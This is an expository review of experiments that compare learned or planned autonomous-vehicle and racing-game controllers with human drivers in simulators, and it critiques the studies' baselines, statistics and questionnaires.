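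In July 2021, a team of four copies of Sophy raced a team of four of the world's best players and lost by 86 points to 70. The researchers then improved the training, enlarged the network and changed the mix of opponents. Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. In the last race, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

Unlike Abdelrahman, Wurman and colleagues also list how the contest was unequal. Sophy received the exact position and speed of nearby cars, including those behind it, while the humans had to check their mirrors. It reacted in about 25 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 often quoted for professional athletes. The humans could change gear and adjust the traction control, but Sophy could not. The team retrained Sophy with reaction delays of up to 250 milliseconds, and it still set superhuman lap times.

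A later agent, described by Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, does without the position data and uses only a small forward camera image and the car's own motion and control data. Starting last of twenty, it won by a larger margin than either a human expert or a human champion did from the same position. The agent and each human raced separately against the game's built-in drivers, and the researchers compared their winning margins and how long they spent touching other cars. This is a fairer test of skill than Sophy's, but it can't show what the agent is like to race against.

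Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, point out that most people can recognise a driver who wins "while maintaining good sportsmanship", but that it is hard to write this as a reward formula. They had a language model write candidate reward functions from a text description and trained a car on each. A second model then compared the results on video, and a person commented on the best one. Some of the cars were competitive with Sophy. Human drivers are still needed, because video doesn't show how it felt to race against the car.

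Ordinary players now race against Sophy at home. Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* describes a mode in which one person races four Sophy cars at beginner, intermediate or expert level. Gran Turismo's *Paid DLC "Power Pack"* (2025) describes an add-on in which Sophy drives the opponents in all 50 races. This must amount to far more shared driving than any laboratory could arrange. But the feedback Sony AI said it was looking forward to was players' social media posts, and those players have chosen to race.

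### Does it matter that the cars are not real?

People playing a driving game know that a crash will only lose them time. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, tested how much this kind of knowledge changes people's driving. They recruited 240 people online and put them in pairs to drive towards each other on a single-lane road. One driver had to swerve off the road, losing time and therefore money, or they would crash and both earn nothing for that round. Half the pairs drove virtual cars in Unity, and the other half drove palm-sized robot cars on a model landscape, through the same kind of browser window and with the same controls.

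No learned controller took part, but the result matters for anyone who tests one in a game. Without driver assistance or a way to send messages, the virtual cars crashed in 18.7% of rounds and the robot cars in 11.3%. When the drivers could send each other short messages, the figures were 22.7% and 10.7%. Nobody could be hurt in either version, and a crash cost the same money in both, so using physical cars was apparently enough to reduce crashes.

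A game may therefore exaggerate how often people crash. Two humans in a Unity game crashed in about a fifth of their encounters, which gives a rough idea of what Abdelrahman's missing baseline might have looked like. That rate can't replace the baseline, because Shirado and colleagues designed their road to force a conflict and Abdelrahman gave each car its own lane. But it suggests that the 14 failed laps out of 55 weren't necessarily caused by the AV or by people who resent it.

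Subtracting a third from every crash count from a game would be the wrong way to correct for this, because the other results did not all shift in the same direction. Without messages, pairs took turns giving way more often with virtual cars (15.3% of rounds) than with robot cars (4.7%). With messages, they did so more often with robot cars (24.7%) than with virtual cars (17.3%).

Some pairs had cars that automatically steered out of the way at the last moment, using a fixed rule rather than a learned policy. Crashes fell sharply, but people also stopped taking turns. Drivers gave way before the collision warning 37.9% of the time without the system and 6.6% of the time with it. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had already seen automatic steering suppress turn-taking in an earlier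 version with robot cars. In both experiments, the automatic steering was in the participants' own cars. Drivers might learn to rely in the same way on an AV that always moves aside for them, but five laps per person is probably too few to show this.

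## A moving cockpit in traffic with more or fewer learned cars

Unlike a driving game, the simulator at the Politecnico di Milano has a moving cockpit that lets the driver feel, to some extent, the car brake and lean into a bend. In *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout*, Ferrarotti, Luca and colleagues (2024) had ten people drive it through a simulated roundabout. The *AV share*, the percentage of the other cars that a learned policy drives, was 20% in one version and 80% in the other. Most participants felt safer with 80%.

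The participant was the only person in this traffic. A traffic model controlled the cars that Ferrarotti and colleagues call human-driven, which made up 80% of the cars in the version with 20% AVs. The study can therefore compare a learned policy only with a traffic model, not with people.

### A roundabout matched to its queues

The roundabout is a real one in Milan, small and busy, with four legs and a single lane. *Model of autonomous driving in a roundabout scenario* (Uccello, 2023), a master's thesis by one of the co-authors, describes how the team measured its traffic. Eight observers, two on each leg, noted number plates and queue lengths from 8:30 to 9:30 a.m. The team then adjusted seven settings in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, until the average and longest simulated queues matched the real ones as closely as possible. The settings include a reaction time (0.505 seconds),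 the shortest time gap a driver will enter (1.78 seconds) and "impatience", a willingness to get in the way of a car that has priority.

Matching queues is a sensible way to get a realistic amount of traffic, but it is a weak check on how considerately drivers behave. Drivers who squeeze into short gaps and pull away slowly could produce the same queue as drivers who wait for longer gaps and pull away fast, though the first group would be much less pleasant to meet on the road.

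The team trained the AVs by proximal policy optimisation, the method Abdelrahman used. The policy is learned but does only part of the driving. It sets the car's acceleration and decides whether to change lane, while SUMO keeps the car on a fixed path. At each step the policy earns

points = largest allowed gap − |speed − target speed|, but never less than 0

and a similar term rewards it for keeping emissions near a target. With an invented target of 10 metres per second and a largest allowed gap of 10, a car doing 8 earns 8 points and a car waiting at the entry earns none. There is no separate penalty for a crash, which costs the policy only the points it could have earned afterwards. There is also no reward for giving way.

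All the AVs use this policy, and a central system sends them the positions and accelerations of the other cars, including the participant's. Raising the proportion of AVs therefore also raises the number of cars that coordinate with each other, so the study can't separate the effect of learned driving from the effect of the data link.

It isn't clear whether the participants encountered this exact policy. According to Uccello, the first tests on the Milan roundabout used a policy trained only on crossing time. *Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility in a Roundabout* (2023) reports the same survey answers but describes a policy retrained to limit sideways acceleration and jolts.

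### What the simulation predicts

Ferrarotti and colleagues also simulated an hour of traffic, 1,540 cars, at each AV share. These are some of the average times to cross the roundabout:

| AV share | AVs | Simulated drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 17.94 s |
| 10% | 17.15 s | 17.32 s |
| 20% | 17.02 s | 17.17 s |
| 80% | 15.98 s | 16.63 s |
| 100% | 15.31 s | – |

Simulated drivers also save time, although nothing about them has changed, presumably because the AVs ahead of them clear the roundabout sooner. Most of the gain comes at low shares of AVs. The first 10% of AVs saves simulated drivers 0.62 seconds, and going from 20% to 80% saves another 0.54. The participants compared 20% with 80%, so they never drove in traffic without AVs. Comparing 0% with 80% would have made the contrast more than twice as large.

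The paper also reports that emissions fell by up to 39%, but this figure is hard to interpret. Each car gets a score from 0 for the cleanest car in that simulation to 1 for the dirtiest, so the average score can fall even when emissions don't. Suppose three cars burn 20, 30 and 40 millilitres of fuel. Their scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.5. If the third car burns 60 instead, the scores become 0, 0.25 and 1, and the average drops to 0.42 although the cars have burned more fuel.

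### Ten people and three questions

The participants were five women and five men aged 22 to 33. They had between one and fifteen years' driving experience but had never driven in a simulator. Each practised for about ten minutes on a simple motorway, drove in both kinds of traffic and then answered three questions. Ferrarotti and colleagues describe two driving scenarios, and Uccello adds that each consisted of four short runs, one from each leg, in which the participant left at the third exit.

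His thesis also covers an earlier test, with twelve people on an invented three-leg roundabout, and two questions that the later paper omits. One was whether the other cars had obeyed the right-of-way rules.

| | Three legs, 12 people | Milan, 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother with 80% / with 20% / no difference | 6 / 4 / 2 | 5 / 4 / 1 |
| Safer with 80% / with 20% / no difference | 3 / 3 / 6 | 8 / 2 / 0 |
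| Preferred 80% / 20% / neither | 6 / 3 / 3 | 7 / 3 / 0 |
| Saw cars break right of way with 80% AVs | 6 | 4 |
| Saw cars break right of way with 20% AVs | 6 | 8 |

The results for smoothness and safety are very different, though the abstract by Ferrarotti and colleagues reports them as the same. On smoothness, the two sides differed by one person. On safety, the split was 8 to 2, and six of the eight chose the strongest answer, though ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time.

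### Could anyone notice half a second?

Half a second alone is probably not enough. It is about 3% of the crossing time, and a cautious participant could easily lose more than that by hesitating at the entry. Uccello mentions that some participants drove very slowly and left long gaps because the sensations of the simulator were new to them.

But the participants also spent time in the queue, which may have differed more. Uccello timed simulated cars from when they appeared on a leg until they left the road network, and got averages of 54.49 seconds with 20% AVs and 49.01 with 80%. These averages are much rougher than the hourly figures because they come from simulations of only 100 seconds, in which about 40 cars finished. A driver might well notice a difference of 5.5 seconds, but *Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility in a Roundabout* describes even the full saving, 13% compared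 with traffic without AVs, as hard to perceive for someone busy driving.

The answers fit that description. Besides the 5 to 4 split on smoothness, only two people agreed that the cars in front had waited too long in the traffic with 20% AVs, and only one agreed in the traffic with 80% AVs. "Smooth" may also have meant different things to different people. One participant felt safer where cars respected the right of way but rated the traffic with the more aggressive cars as smoother.

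So the participants barely noticed the improvement the team had trained the policy to make, but they did notice a difference in safety, which the reward measured only through crashes.

### Safety and right of way

People's sense of safety probably depended on how many right-of-way violations they saw, as the last two rows of the table suggest. On the three-leg roundabout, as many people saw violations with 20% AVs as with 80%, and equal numbers felt safer in each. In Milan, twice as many people saw violations with 20% AVs as with 80%, and most people felt safer with 80%. Uccello makes the same connection for the Milan drives. This explanation rests on only two tests, and people who felt unsafe may have remembered more violations afterwards. But crossing times explain the answers less well, because the average time inside the three-leg roundabout fell by a quarter between 20% and 80% AVs,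 while the answers on safety were evenly split.

If this is right, the participants may have been reacting mainly to bad simulated drivers. Uccello gives two causes for the violations in the earlier test. The AVs, trained only to save time, tried to enter gaps that were too small. SUMO's cars also failed to detect participants who cut the corner, because SUMO represents each car as a single point and checks for it only near the expected path. He narrowed the road for the Milan version to reduce the second problem, but violations continued.

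A real driver would have seen the participant's car. In *SUMO Roundabout Simulation with Human in the Loop*, Previati and Mastinu (2023) justify putting a live driver in the simulation by arguing that even calibrated driver models can't completely reproduce how people interact with traffic. That is a good reason, but it also applies to the simulated human drivers on the roundabout. More AVs meant fewer of these models, so the AVs could have seemed safer without being any safer than real drivers.

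The particular traffic may also have affected how participants reacted. Uccello fixed the traffic in the earlier test so that he could repeat each run exactly. If he did the same in Milan, all ten participants met nearly the same cars at about the same moments, at least until their own driving changed the traffic. One badly timed entry by a simulated driver could then have frightened most of them. Generating new traffic for each participant would fix this, but recruiting a hundred more people would not.

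### Order and blinding

Ferrarotti and colleagues don't report which traffic came first. Uccello's plan lists the 80% run first on every leg, followed immediately by the 20% run. He alternated the order between participants in the earlier test but doesn't mention doing so in Milan. If the order never changed, people already knew each leg when they drove it with 20% AVs. This should have made the 20% runs feel easier, so practice is unlikely to explain the result. Growing nausea would have made them feel harder. Both effects should be small because the two runs were back to back.

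Participants were probably better blinded than the published paper suggests. The form in the thesis refers only to scenarios 1 and 2, and the experimenters did not tell participants how the two differed. One of the answers printed in the paper begins "Traffic in the scenario with 20% of AVs was definitely safer", and anyone who read that would have been judging AVs as well as the drive, but the team seems to have relabelled the answers for publication.

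However, the experimenters asked participants to look for differences in safety, crossing time and realism, which made it awkward to answer "no difference". Nobody in Milan gave that answer about safety. Half the participants in the earlier test did, although they also knew that the two scenarios differed.

Driving data would have helped here, because hard braking and near misses depend less than questionnaire answers on what a participant thinks the experimenter wants to hear. The simulator stores its data as it runs, but the paper reports only the questionnaire. It also doesn't say how many AVs each participant interacted with, which could be very few on a short run.

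### How the team reads its own result

In *Traffic simulation with human in the loop*, Previati, Mastinu and colleagues (2023) report the twelve-person test and rightly call for "further extensive statistical investigation". They also take the six people who felt no difference in safety as a sign that drivers easily accept AVs. But those six did not know that the AV share had changed, so their answers don't show that they accept AVs.

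Ferrarotti and colleagues draw "a few tentative conclusions" when they present the Milan answers, but by the end of the paper they describe a "notable preference" for traffic with more AVs. Santin, Luca and colleagues (2025), in *AI and 5G for CCAM*, go further, writing that participants rated the AVs safer than human-driven vehicles. The questionnaire in Uccello's thesis covers only the traffic as a whole, not either kind of car, and the only human-driven vehicle was the participant's own.

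*AI@EDGE*, a web page from the laboratory at Politecnico di Milano, states that most drivers had positive impressions and reported no disturbing behaviour by AVs. Yet four of the ten drivers said that more than one car broke the right-of-way rules in the traffic with 80% AVs. They could not have known whether those cars were AVs.

The European project behind this work ended in December 2023. Santin and colleagues still describe the tests as preliminary.

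### What the cockpit adds

In the simulator, cables pull a platform six metres square across the floor, a screen wraps 270 degrees around the driver, and displays serve as mirrors. The seat belts tighten under braking, air cushions in the seat press on the body in bends, and eight shakers produce vibration. The platform can travel only 4.2 metres. At a steady 3 metres per second squared, it would cover that distance from rest in about 1.7 seconds (√(2 × 4.2 / 3)), so the belts and cushions have to convey the feeling of any longer acceleration.

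This realism was also useful in a different test. Uccello recorded an AV's drive around the three-leg roundabout and replayed it in the cockpit with a passenger on board. The car had gone around at up to 40 km/h, and the passenger felt too ill for a second run. When Uccello capped the speed at about 20 km/h, the passenger managed several runs. *Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility in a Roundabout* reports a sideways acceleration of more than 1 g under the original policy and less than 0.5 g after retraining. The problem did not show up in the crossing times, and an ordinary game would not have made anyone feel ill in the same way.

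A realistic simulator can also make people sick. Of the fourteen people who came to the Milan test, four felt too sick to finish, a share close to the top of the range that Hock and colleagues give for simulators. Uccello attributes the sickness to inexperience and the tight curves. The published paper mentions only the ten who finished, and those who left may well have been the most sensitive to abrupt driving.

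A better cockpit improves what the participant feels, which matters a lot for judging comfort and somewhat less for judging whether another car gave way. Those feelings may not carry over to a real road. A better cockpit also doesn't make SUMO's cars drive like people, or make up for the lack of a human-human baseline and of drives without AVs.

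## Linked simulators: the same manoeuvre with a human and with an AV

Linking two simulators can supply the human-human baseline that the Milan study lacked. A participant can carry out a manoeuvre with another participant and then with an AV, in the same virtual car on the same road. Flaws in the simulator, such as a narrow view or a vague brake pedal, affect both encounters, so much of their effect cancels out when researchers take the difference between the two. The comparison may show that the AV does worse than a human driver, or that people crash into each other just as often.

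Researchers who have both people and an AV perform a manoeuvre also need to study how it affects the drivers around them. Scarì and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Hang, Zhang and Lv in which either a controller or one of two participants changed lanes, while three other people in the next lane responded. The analysis mostly compared the controller's driving with that of the two participants. This provides a human baseline for skill, but reveals little about how the three people who had to make room experienced the controller.

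### A planner that counts on a reaction

The AV that Scarì and colleagues tested is derived from a planner that Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues described in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). At the time, automated cars usually predicted where other drivers were heading and planned to stay out of their way, which made the cars overcautious and hard for other drivers to understand. Sadigh and colleagues pointed out that other drivers react to what the car does, so the car can plan with those reactions in mind.

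Their planner works in short cycles. It searches for the best sequence of steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and for each sequence it considers, it predicts how the nearby driver would respond. It then carries out the first step of the best sequence and starts again from the new positions. In symbols, the AV chooses

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R( x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R) )

Here x₀ is the current state of both cars, u_R is the AV's planned sequence of controls, and R_R is the AV's reward. The last term, u_H*(x₀, u_R), is the human driver's predicted response to that plan. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader–follower game, in which the AV moves first and the human responds.

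Suppose the AV needs to move into a lane where a human-driven car is almost level with it. A planner that assumes the driver will hold a constant speed predicts a crash and waits. This planner instead predicts that the driver will slow down a little to avoid a crash, so it pulls in.

To make such predictions, the planner needs a model of what drivers want, which Sadigh and colleagues learned from data. They assumed that a driver also maximises a reward, R_H = w · φ, where φ is a list of features, such as the distances to the road edge and to other cars, and w gives each feature a weight. *Inverse reinforcement learning* finds the weights that make recorded human driving most probable, assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the action with the highest reward. If braking is worth 2 points and swerving 1, for example, the odds are e² to e¹, so the predicted probability of braking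 is about 73%. Engineers specified the AV's own reward, so the controller was only partly learned.

Some of the resulting manoeuvres look like deliberate signals, although nobody programmed any signals. The AV merged in front of a human driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to send them into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that the human would go first. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues later reported in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) that this kind of planning was more efficient than treating the human driver as a moving obstacle.

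The early evidence from live drivers was thin. Scarì and colleagues describe a test with eight participants, who watched the road from above and drove either attentively or while distracted. The researchers compared averaged paths by eye and systematically analysed only coarse outcomes, such as whether the person gave way. Because it included distracted driving, this may have been the test of a companion planner that nudges into a person's lane to find out how they drive. *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, described that planner the same year.

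If people give way to the AV, it can evidently influence them. But they may have hated the interaction, and they might have given way just as often to a human who drove the same way.

The formula also has the predicted driver respond to the AV's whole plan, including moves the AV has not made yet. No live driver can do this, because a live driver sees only what the car has done so far and has to guess the rest.

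### Ten pairs on a merging lane

Nine years later, Scarì and colleagues tested a modified version of this planner. They gave it a more realistic model of how a car moves, changed its limits on acceleration and steering to suit their simulator, and then had to retune the weights in its reward. A poor result could therefore come from the retuning rather than the original idea.

They chose their measures using a framework adapted from research on human–robot interaction. It has four domains, ranging from the driver's experience to the AV's abilities, and they took one measure from each.

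| Domain | What it covers | Measure in the merging test |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction effect | Whether the encounter leaves the driver feeling safe, comfortable and trusting | Perceived safety, reported with buttons on the steering wheel |
| Interaction perception | Whether the driver finds the AV understandable, predictable and socially appropriate | Questionnaire about differences between the cars |
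| Interaction effort | How much mental and physical work the encounter takes | Time spent looking at the other car |
| Interaction ability | How well the AV handles the encounter | Collisions, and which car went first |

Tests of new controllers usually cover only the bottom row. The framework is a useful reminder of the other three, but it has no method for weighing them against each other, and an AV can easily do well in one and badly in another.

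The twenty participants, who took part in ten pairs, were mostly students and researchers at Delft University of Technology, so many already knew something about automated driving. Partners wore noise-cancelling headphones and were not allowed to talk, so they could not negotiate aloud. The experimenters told them they would meet only each other.

Each pair practised ten merges together. Each participant then drove forty merges, ten in each of four conditions. The participant drove either on the motorway or on the ramp, and the vehicle in the other position was either the partner's or an AV.

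### How many merges were there?

Scarì and colleagues report 200 trials in each condition and 14 collisions, 3 with a human partner and 11 with an AV. These trials count participants, not merges. There were twice as many merges with the AV, so the almost fourfold difference in collisions overstates the difference in the rate per merge. Twenty participants each drove twenty merges with a human partner, but two of them took part in each merge, so there were 200 separate merges. Only one participant took part in each AV merge, which gives 400.

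| Other driver | Collisions | Per participant-trial | Per merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| AV | 11 | 11 of 400 (2.75%) | 11 of 400 (2.75%) |

The two human conditions cover the same merges, each with one driver on the motorway and one on the ramp. If the researchers had counted each collision once per driver, both conditions would show the same number. They list two collisions for one condition and one for the other, so they must have counted each collision once, and the fair denominator is 200.

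Per merge, the AV collided a little less than twice as often as a human driver. It had eleven collisions in 400 merges, compared with about six expected at the human rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the human baseline, it would have been natural to blame the AV for all eleven. The human rate may be more striking, because licensed drivers who had just practised the manoeuvre hit each other about once in every 67 merges. Merging in this simulator was evidently much harder than on a road.

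The merging order also differed only slightly. The car already on the motorway usually stayed ahead, whether a person or the AV drove it, although participants on the ramp pulled in front of the AV less often than in front of a person (p = 0.024). Scarì and colleagues point out that a developer who looked only at the bottom row of the framework would conclude that this AV merges about as well as people do.

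### Eyes and buttons

The other measures gave less favourable results. The team estimated workload, the effort that driving takes, using the eye trackers in the headsets. They added the head angle to the eye angle and counted a look whenever the driver's gaze reached the nearest visible part of the other car or turned more than 50 degrees to the side. In one merge between two human drivers, the driver on the motorway looked across four times, for 2.22 seconds in total.

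Participants looked at the AV for significantly longer than at another person's car, whether they were driving on the motorway or the ramp. Scarì and colleagues conclude that the AV was harder to understand. That is plausible, but they measured total looking time, and a slower merge leaves more time for looking. Dividing looking time by the duration of each merge would have corrected for this. People may also watch a car because it worries them, rather than because it takes effort to understand.

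The virtual cars had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to check beside and behind them. Some found the headset tiring and may have turned less towards the end. Shuffling the trials spreads this tiredness over all four conditions, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between AVs and people. The number of seconds might still differ in a real car, where a quick glance at a mirror would often be enough.

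Participants reported how safe they felt by pressing one of two buttons on the steering wheel whenever the feeling changed, and a display on the wheel showed the current level. The main comparison uses the level when the merging car crossed the lane marking. Participants felt safe less often, and unsafe more often, when the other car was an AV. Scarì and colleagues attribute the drop in perceived safety to the condition in which the participant merged from the ramp. Updating their rating while merging was an extra task, but participants had to do it with both kinds of partner.

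Neither analysis includes the 14 collisions. Scarì and colleagues left them out because they wanted to study typical merges and thought crashes would distort the averages. Excluding them makes sense for gaze, but for perceived safety it removes the encounters that people would surely have rated worst. Eleven of the 14 involved the AV. Still, putting those 11 back among 400 AV merges could raise the share that felt unsafe by less than three percentage points.

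### What the paint gave away

The participants' cars were yellow and blue, and the AVs were green and grey, so that people could describe each car afterwards. Of the 20 participants, 13 said that cars of different colours had behaved differently. They rated the size of the difference at 3.75 out of 5 on average. One complained that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Another called the yellow car normal and the green or grey one aggressive and reckless.

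One might expect these complaints about a planner that assumes other drivers already know its plan. Badly tuned weights could give the same impression, and the questionnaire included a direct question about colours, which may have encouraged people to find differences. Still, the question alone is unlikely to have led so many people to pick out the AVs as the odd ones.

More seriously, the paint affected the merges themselves. One participant reported overtaking when they saw certain cars, because they had learned to "foresee a dangerous behaviour because of the colour of the car". This driver changed the encounter before the AV did anything. After the first few merges, longer looks and lower ratings may partly reflect what people remembered about green and grey cars. This could also happen on a road, since real AVs are often recognisable, but the experiment was supposed to measure reactions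 to the driving alone.

People also reacted in opposite ways. Of the 13 who noticed a difference, five took the initiative and seven became more cautious. If some drivers speed up to get ahead of an AV and others let it go first, the overall count of who went first may hardly change, even though nearly everyone is driving differently.

The human baseline is also biased, because each participant merged with the same person thirty times, including ten practice runs, but had no practice with the AV. Part of the AV's disadvantage could be due to unfamiliarity, which might fade. The team could have checked this by giving participants practice merges with the AV or by swapping partners halfway through.

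### Three AVs at a New York junction

In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared three styles of AV with each other, whereas Scarì and colleagues compared one AV with people. They recruited 56 licensed drivers in New York City, six of whom stopped because of motion sickness. The remaining 50, wearing headsets, drove through each of four kinds of junction once with each style of AV, in random order.

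All three AVs matched the participant's speed so as to arrive at the same time, and then diverged:

- The *non-yielding* AV drove straight on.
- The *yielding* AV slowed down, crept to the edge of the junction at a constant speed, and then went.
- The *contingent* AV consulted a neural network trained on encounters between pairs of human drivers. If the network judged that it was not yet appropriate to cross, the AV kept slowing and consulted it again.

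The network decided only whether to go or wait. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that many simulators use for background traffic, controlled the speed of all three AVs.

Participants preferred the contingent AV. On five-point scales, they felt more relaxed with it than with the yielding AV (by 0.55 points) or the non-yielding one (by 0.90), and less stressed (by 0.49 and 0.78, respectively). They hesitated most with the yielding AV, and about equally little with the contingent and non-yielding ones.

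The interviews help to explain this. Twenty participants called the non-yielding AV aggressive, but some found it easy to deal with because it was obviously going to go. The yielding AV was slow enough not to frighten anyone, but people could not tell whether it was waiting for them. Participants said little about the contingent AV, which is probably a good sign.

### Who went first

The simulator also recorded every movement of both cars. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* analyses these recordings and lists who crossed first at each junction. Adding up the counts gives:

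| AV style | Participant first | AV first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-yielding | 10 | 185 |
| Yielding | 151 | 48 |
| Contingent | 116 | 84 |

The AV that was supposed to yield every time went first in about a quarter of its encounters. One participant described waiting until it eventually went. Slowing down to yield works only if the other driver recognises it as an offer to go first. Another participant had experienced the same problem with a real Waymo car in San Francisco, where the two sometimes sat facing each other for up to 30 seconds.

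The contingent AV also responded to priority to some extent. At the three junctions where one car had the right of way, the AV went first in 41 of 75 encounters when it had priority and in 23 of 75 when the participant did. Only four of the 50 participants mentioned the legal rule of yielding to the car on the right, while 46 said they decide by who arrives first. By matching the participant's speed, the AVs removed arrival order, the cue people rely on most. This makes the encounters more revealing but also more awkward than those at most junctions.

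Yang and colleagues conclude that AVs should respond to other drivers in familiar ways. Their results clearly favour the contingent AV, but unlike the others, it both responded to the participant and had learned from people when to go. An AV with a hand-written rule that lets the nearer car go first would also respond to the participant, so including one would have shown whether the human data added anything.

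Familiarity is also a doubtful explanation, because participants could dislike driving that felt familiar. The contingent AV scored highest for resembling real traffic, at 8.27 out of 10, but the non-yielding AV scored 7.41. When participants reacted strongly against the non-yielding AV, the experimenters asked whether its driving felt familiar. All but two said it did, because they expected such driving in New York. One participant found an encounter with it very stressful and rated it 10 for realism.

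The ratings cover only the 544 encounters, out of 600, in which participants noticed the other car. They missed the yielding AV 26 times, the non-yielding one 18 times and the contingent one 12 times. Leaving these encounters out is reasonable when asking how the other car's driving felt, but a driver's failure to see the AV is relevant to whether people can share a junction with it safely.

### The missing person at the junction

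No participant in this experiment encountered another human driver, so the contingent AV might still be more stressful than a person. The alternatives were also weak baselines, because neither responded to the participant's actions.

Some of the same researchers had tested pairs of human drivers in the same simulator software. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) describes 85 pairs, 43 in New York and 42 in Israel, who met at junctions where it was unclear who should go first. In one scenario, the two drivers approached from opposite directions and both turned left. Yang and colleagues used the same manoeuvre at one of their four junctions.

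These pairs are a poor substitute for the missing baseline because the encounters differed in more than the driver. An AV can copy the participant's speed all the way to the junction, which a person could hardly do. DiPirro and colleagues used timed traffic lights before the junction to make two people arrive together, and Scarì and colleagues used cruise control. The participants also differed, and those who met the AVs knew beforehand that they would.

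### Reading a response map

A questionnaire after each encounter records how it felt overall, while a *response map* describes what the driver did from moment to moment. The map is a formula that computes the driver's acceleration, on a scale from −1 to 1, from the recent positions of both cars.

A much simplified, invented map might use only d, the AV's distance in metres from the point where the paths cross:

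acceleration = 0.04 · d − 0.8

When the AV is 30 metres away, the result is 0.4 and the driver accelerates. At 20 metres it is zero, and at 10 metres it is −0.4, so the driver brakes. A more cautious driver would have a larger number in place of 0.8 and would start braking when the AV was further away.

The real maps work the same way but with many more inputs. They use both cars' positions over three seconds, ending half a second before the acceleration being predicted to allow for reaction time. Each position has its own weight, and the researchers chose the weights that brought the predictions closest to the recorded acceleration. They fitted a separate map for each junction, AV style and order of crossing, wherever they had enough trials.

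At one junction where both cars turned left and the participant had priority, the maps differed with the AV's driving style. Participants braked as the AV came close when the yielding or contingent AV went first, but accelerated when the non-yielding AV did, apparently because they expected it to be out of the way in time. A developer could use this difference to predict what people will do next, and a rating of "stressful" would not show it.

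This difference may not be purely an effect of the AVs, because the comparison includes only encounters in which the AV crossed first. These encounters involve all 25 participants who drove this version of the junction for the non-yielding AV, but only eight for the yielding AV and nine for the contingent AV. Those who let a hesitant AV go ahead are probably the more hesitant drivers. Everyone met every AV style in the original experiment, but selecting encounters by outcome means that the styles are no longer compared across the same drivers.

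The maps are also less accurate than the reported check implies. The researchers predicted each trial from the others in its group, and every map had an average squared error below 1, out of a possible 4. But a map that always predicted zero could not have an error above 1, since acceleration stays between −1 and 1. Most maps had errors far below 1, but two had errors of about 0.6. At 20 frames a second, each map has 241 weights, and eight trials are very few to fit them with, even if each trial contains many frames.

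### A left turn that shows its intention

A developer may also want to know which part of a controller makes it easier to understand, which a comparison with a human driver can't show. In *Human-Like Implicit Intention Expression for Autonomous Driving Motion Planning*, Liu, Qi and colleagues tested one such part on left turns across oncoming traffic.

The researchers began with 268 encounters that a drone had recorded at a junction in Tianjin. Drivers who went first usually started to steer before the stop line, while those who gave way kept straight for longer before turning. An oncoming driver can therefore guess from the turning car's path whether it will give way, well before either car reaches the point where they might collide.

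Their planner uses this in three steps. A decision tree chooses whether to go or give way. The planner then generates possible paths, but only in the area where human drivers with the same intention drove. Finally, it ranks the paths by speed, comfort and safety, with weights inferred from the recordings by inverse reinforcement learning. The controller is therefore partly learned. The team compared it with a planner that used the same kind of decision tree and learned weights but did not restrict where the path could go.

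Fourteen participants drove straight ahead while the AV turned left in front of them. Each had 20 encounters, 10 with each planner, for a total of 280. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how clearly the AV expressed its intention was 5 with the restricted paths and 3 without. The median rating for how early participants understood that intention was 4 with the restricted paths and 3 without.

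The benefit was largest when the AV had priority or an advantage. When it was unclear which car should go first, the median clarity scores were 4 and 3, and the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.057). This is a little disappointing, because drivers need a hint most in these situations.

No person made the left turn in the simulator, so the claim that the planner is human-like is based on recordings. The planner's paths covered 77% of the area that real drivers used, compared with 67% without the restriction. Participants might still have found a real person's turn much clearer, and they might have disliked a turn even if they understood it. In New York, people could easily tell what the non-yielding AV was about to do, but it was the most stressful of the three.

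### What each comparison isolates

The three experiments are hard to rank, because each holds different things constant.

| Study | Who the participant met | What differed between them | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarì and colleagues | A person or one AV | The whole driving style, as well as colour and familiarity | Which part of the AV's driving caused the difference |
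| Yang and colleagues | Three AVs | How the AV decided when to go | Whether a person would have been less stressful |
| Liu and colleagues | Two AVs | Where the AV's path could go | Whether a person would have been clearer |

Scarì and colleagues found that people had more difficulty dealing with this AV than with a human driver, but their comparison doesn't show an engineer how to improve it. Liu and colleagues' comparison of two AVs does show what to change, but not whether the improved car is good enough, since the better of the two may still be much worse than an ordinary driver.

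None of the experiments whose controllers had learned from human driving included a human baseline. The experiment that did used the planner with hand-tuned weights. A team could make the missing comparison with existing equipment. Each participant would meet a person, a learned policy and a version of that policy with one feature removed, in identical cars and from the same starting gap. Ten merges from the ramp and ten from the motorway in each condition would make sixty per person, 50% more than in Delft. Fatigue might be the main obstacle, so the team would probably have to spread the merges over two days.

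## Whether people can tell an AV from a human driver, and whether being told changes their driving

Researchers may put a person and an AV in identical cars so that participants judge only the driving. Some use this setup to test whether people can tell if a person or an AV is driving. This is called a *driving Turing test*, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which.

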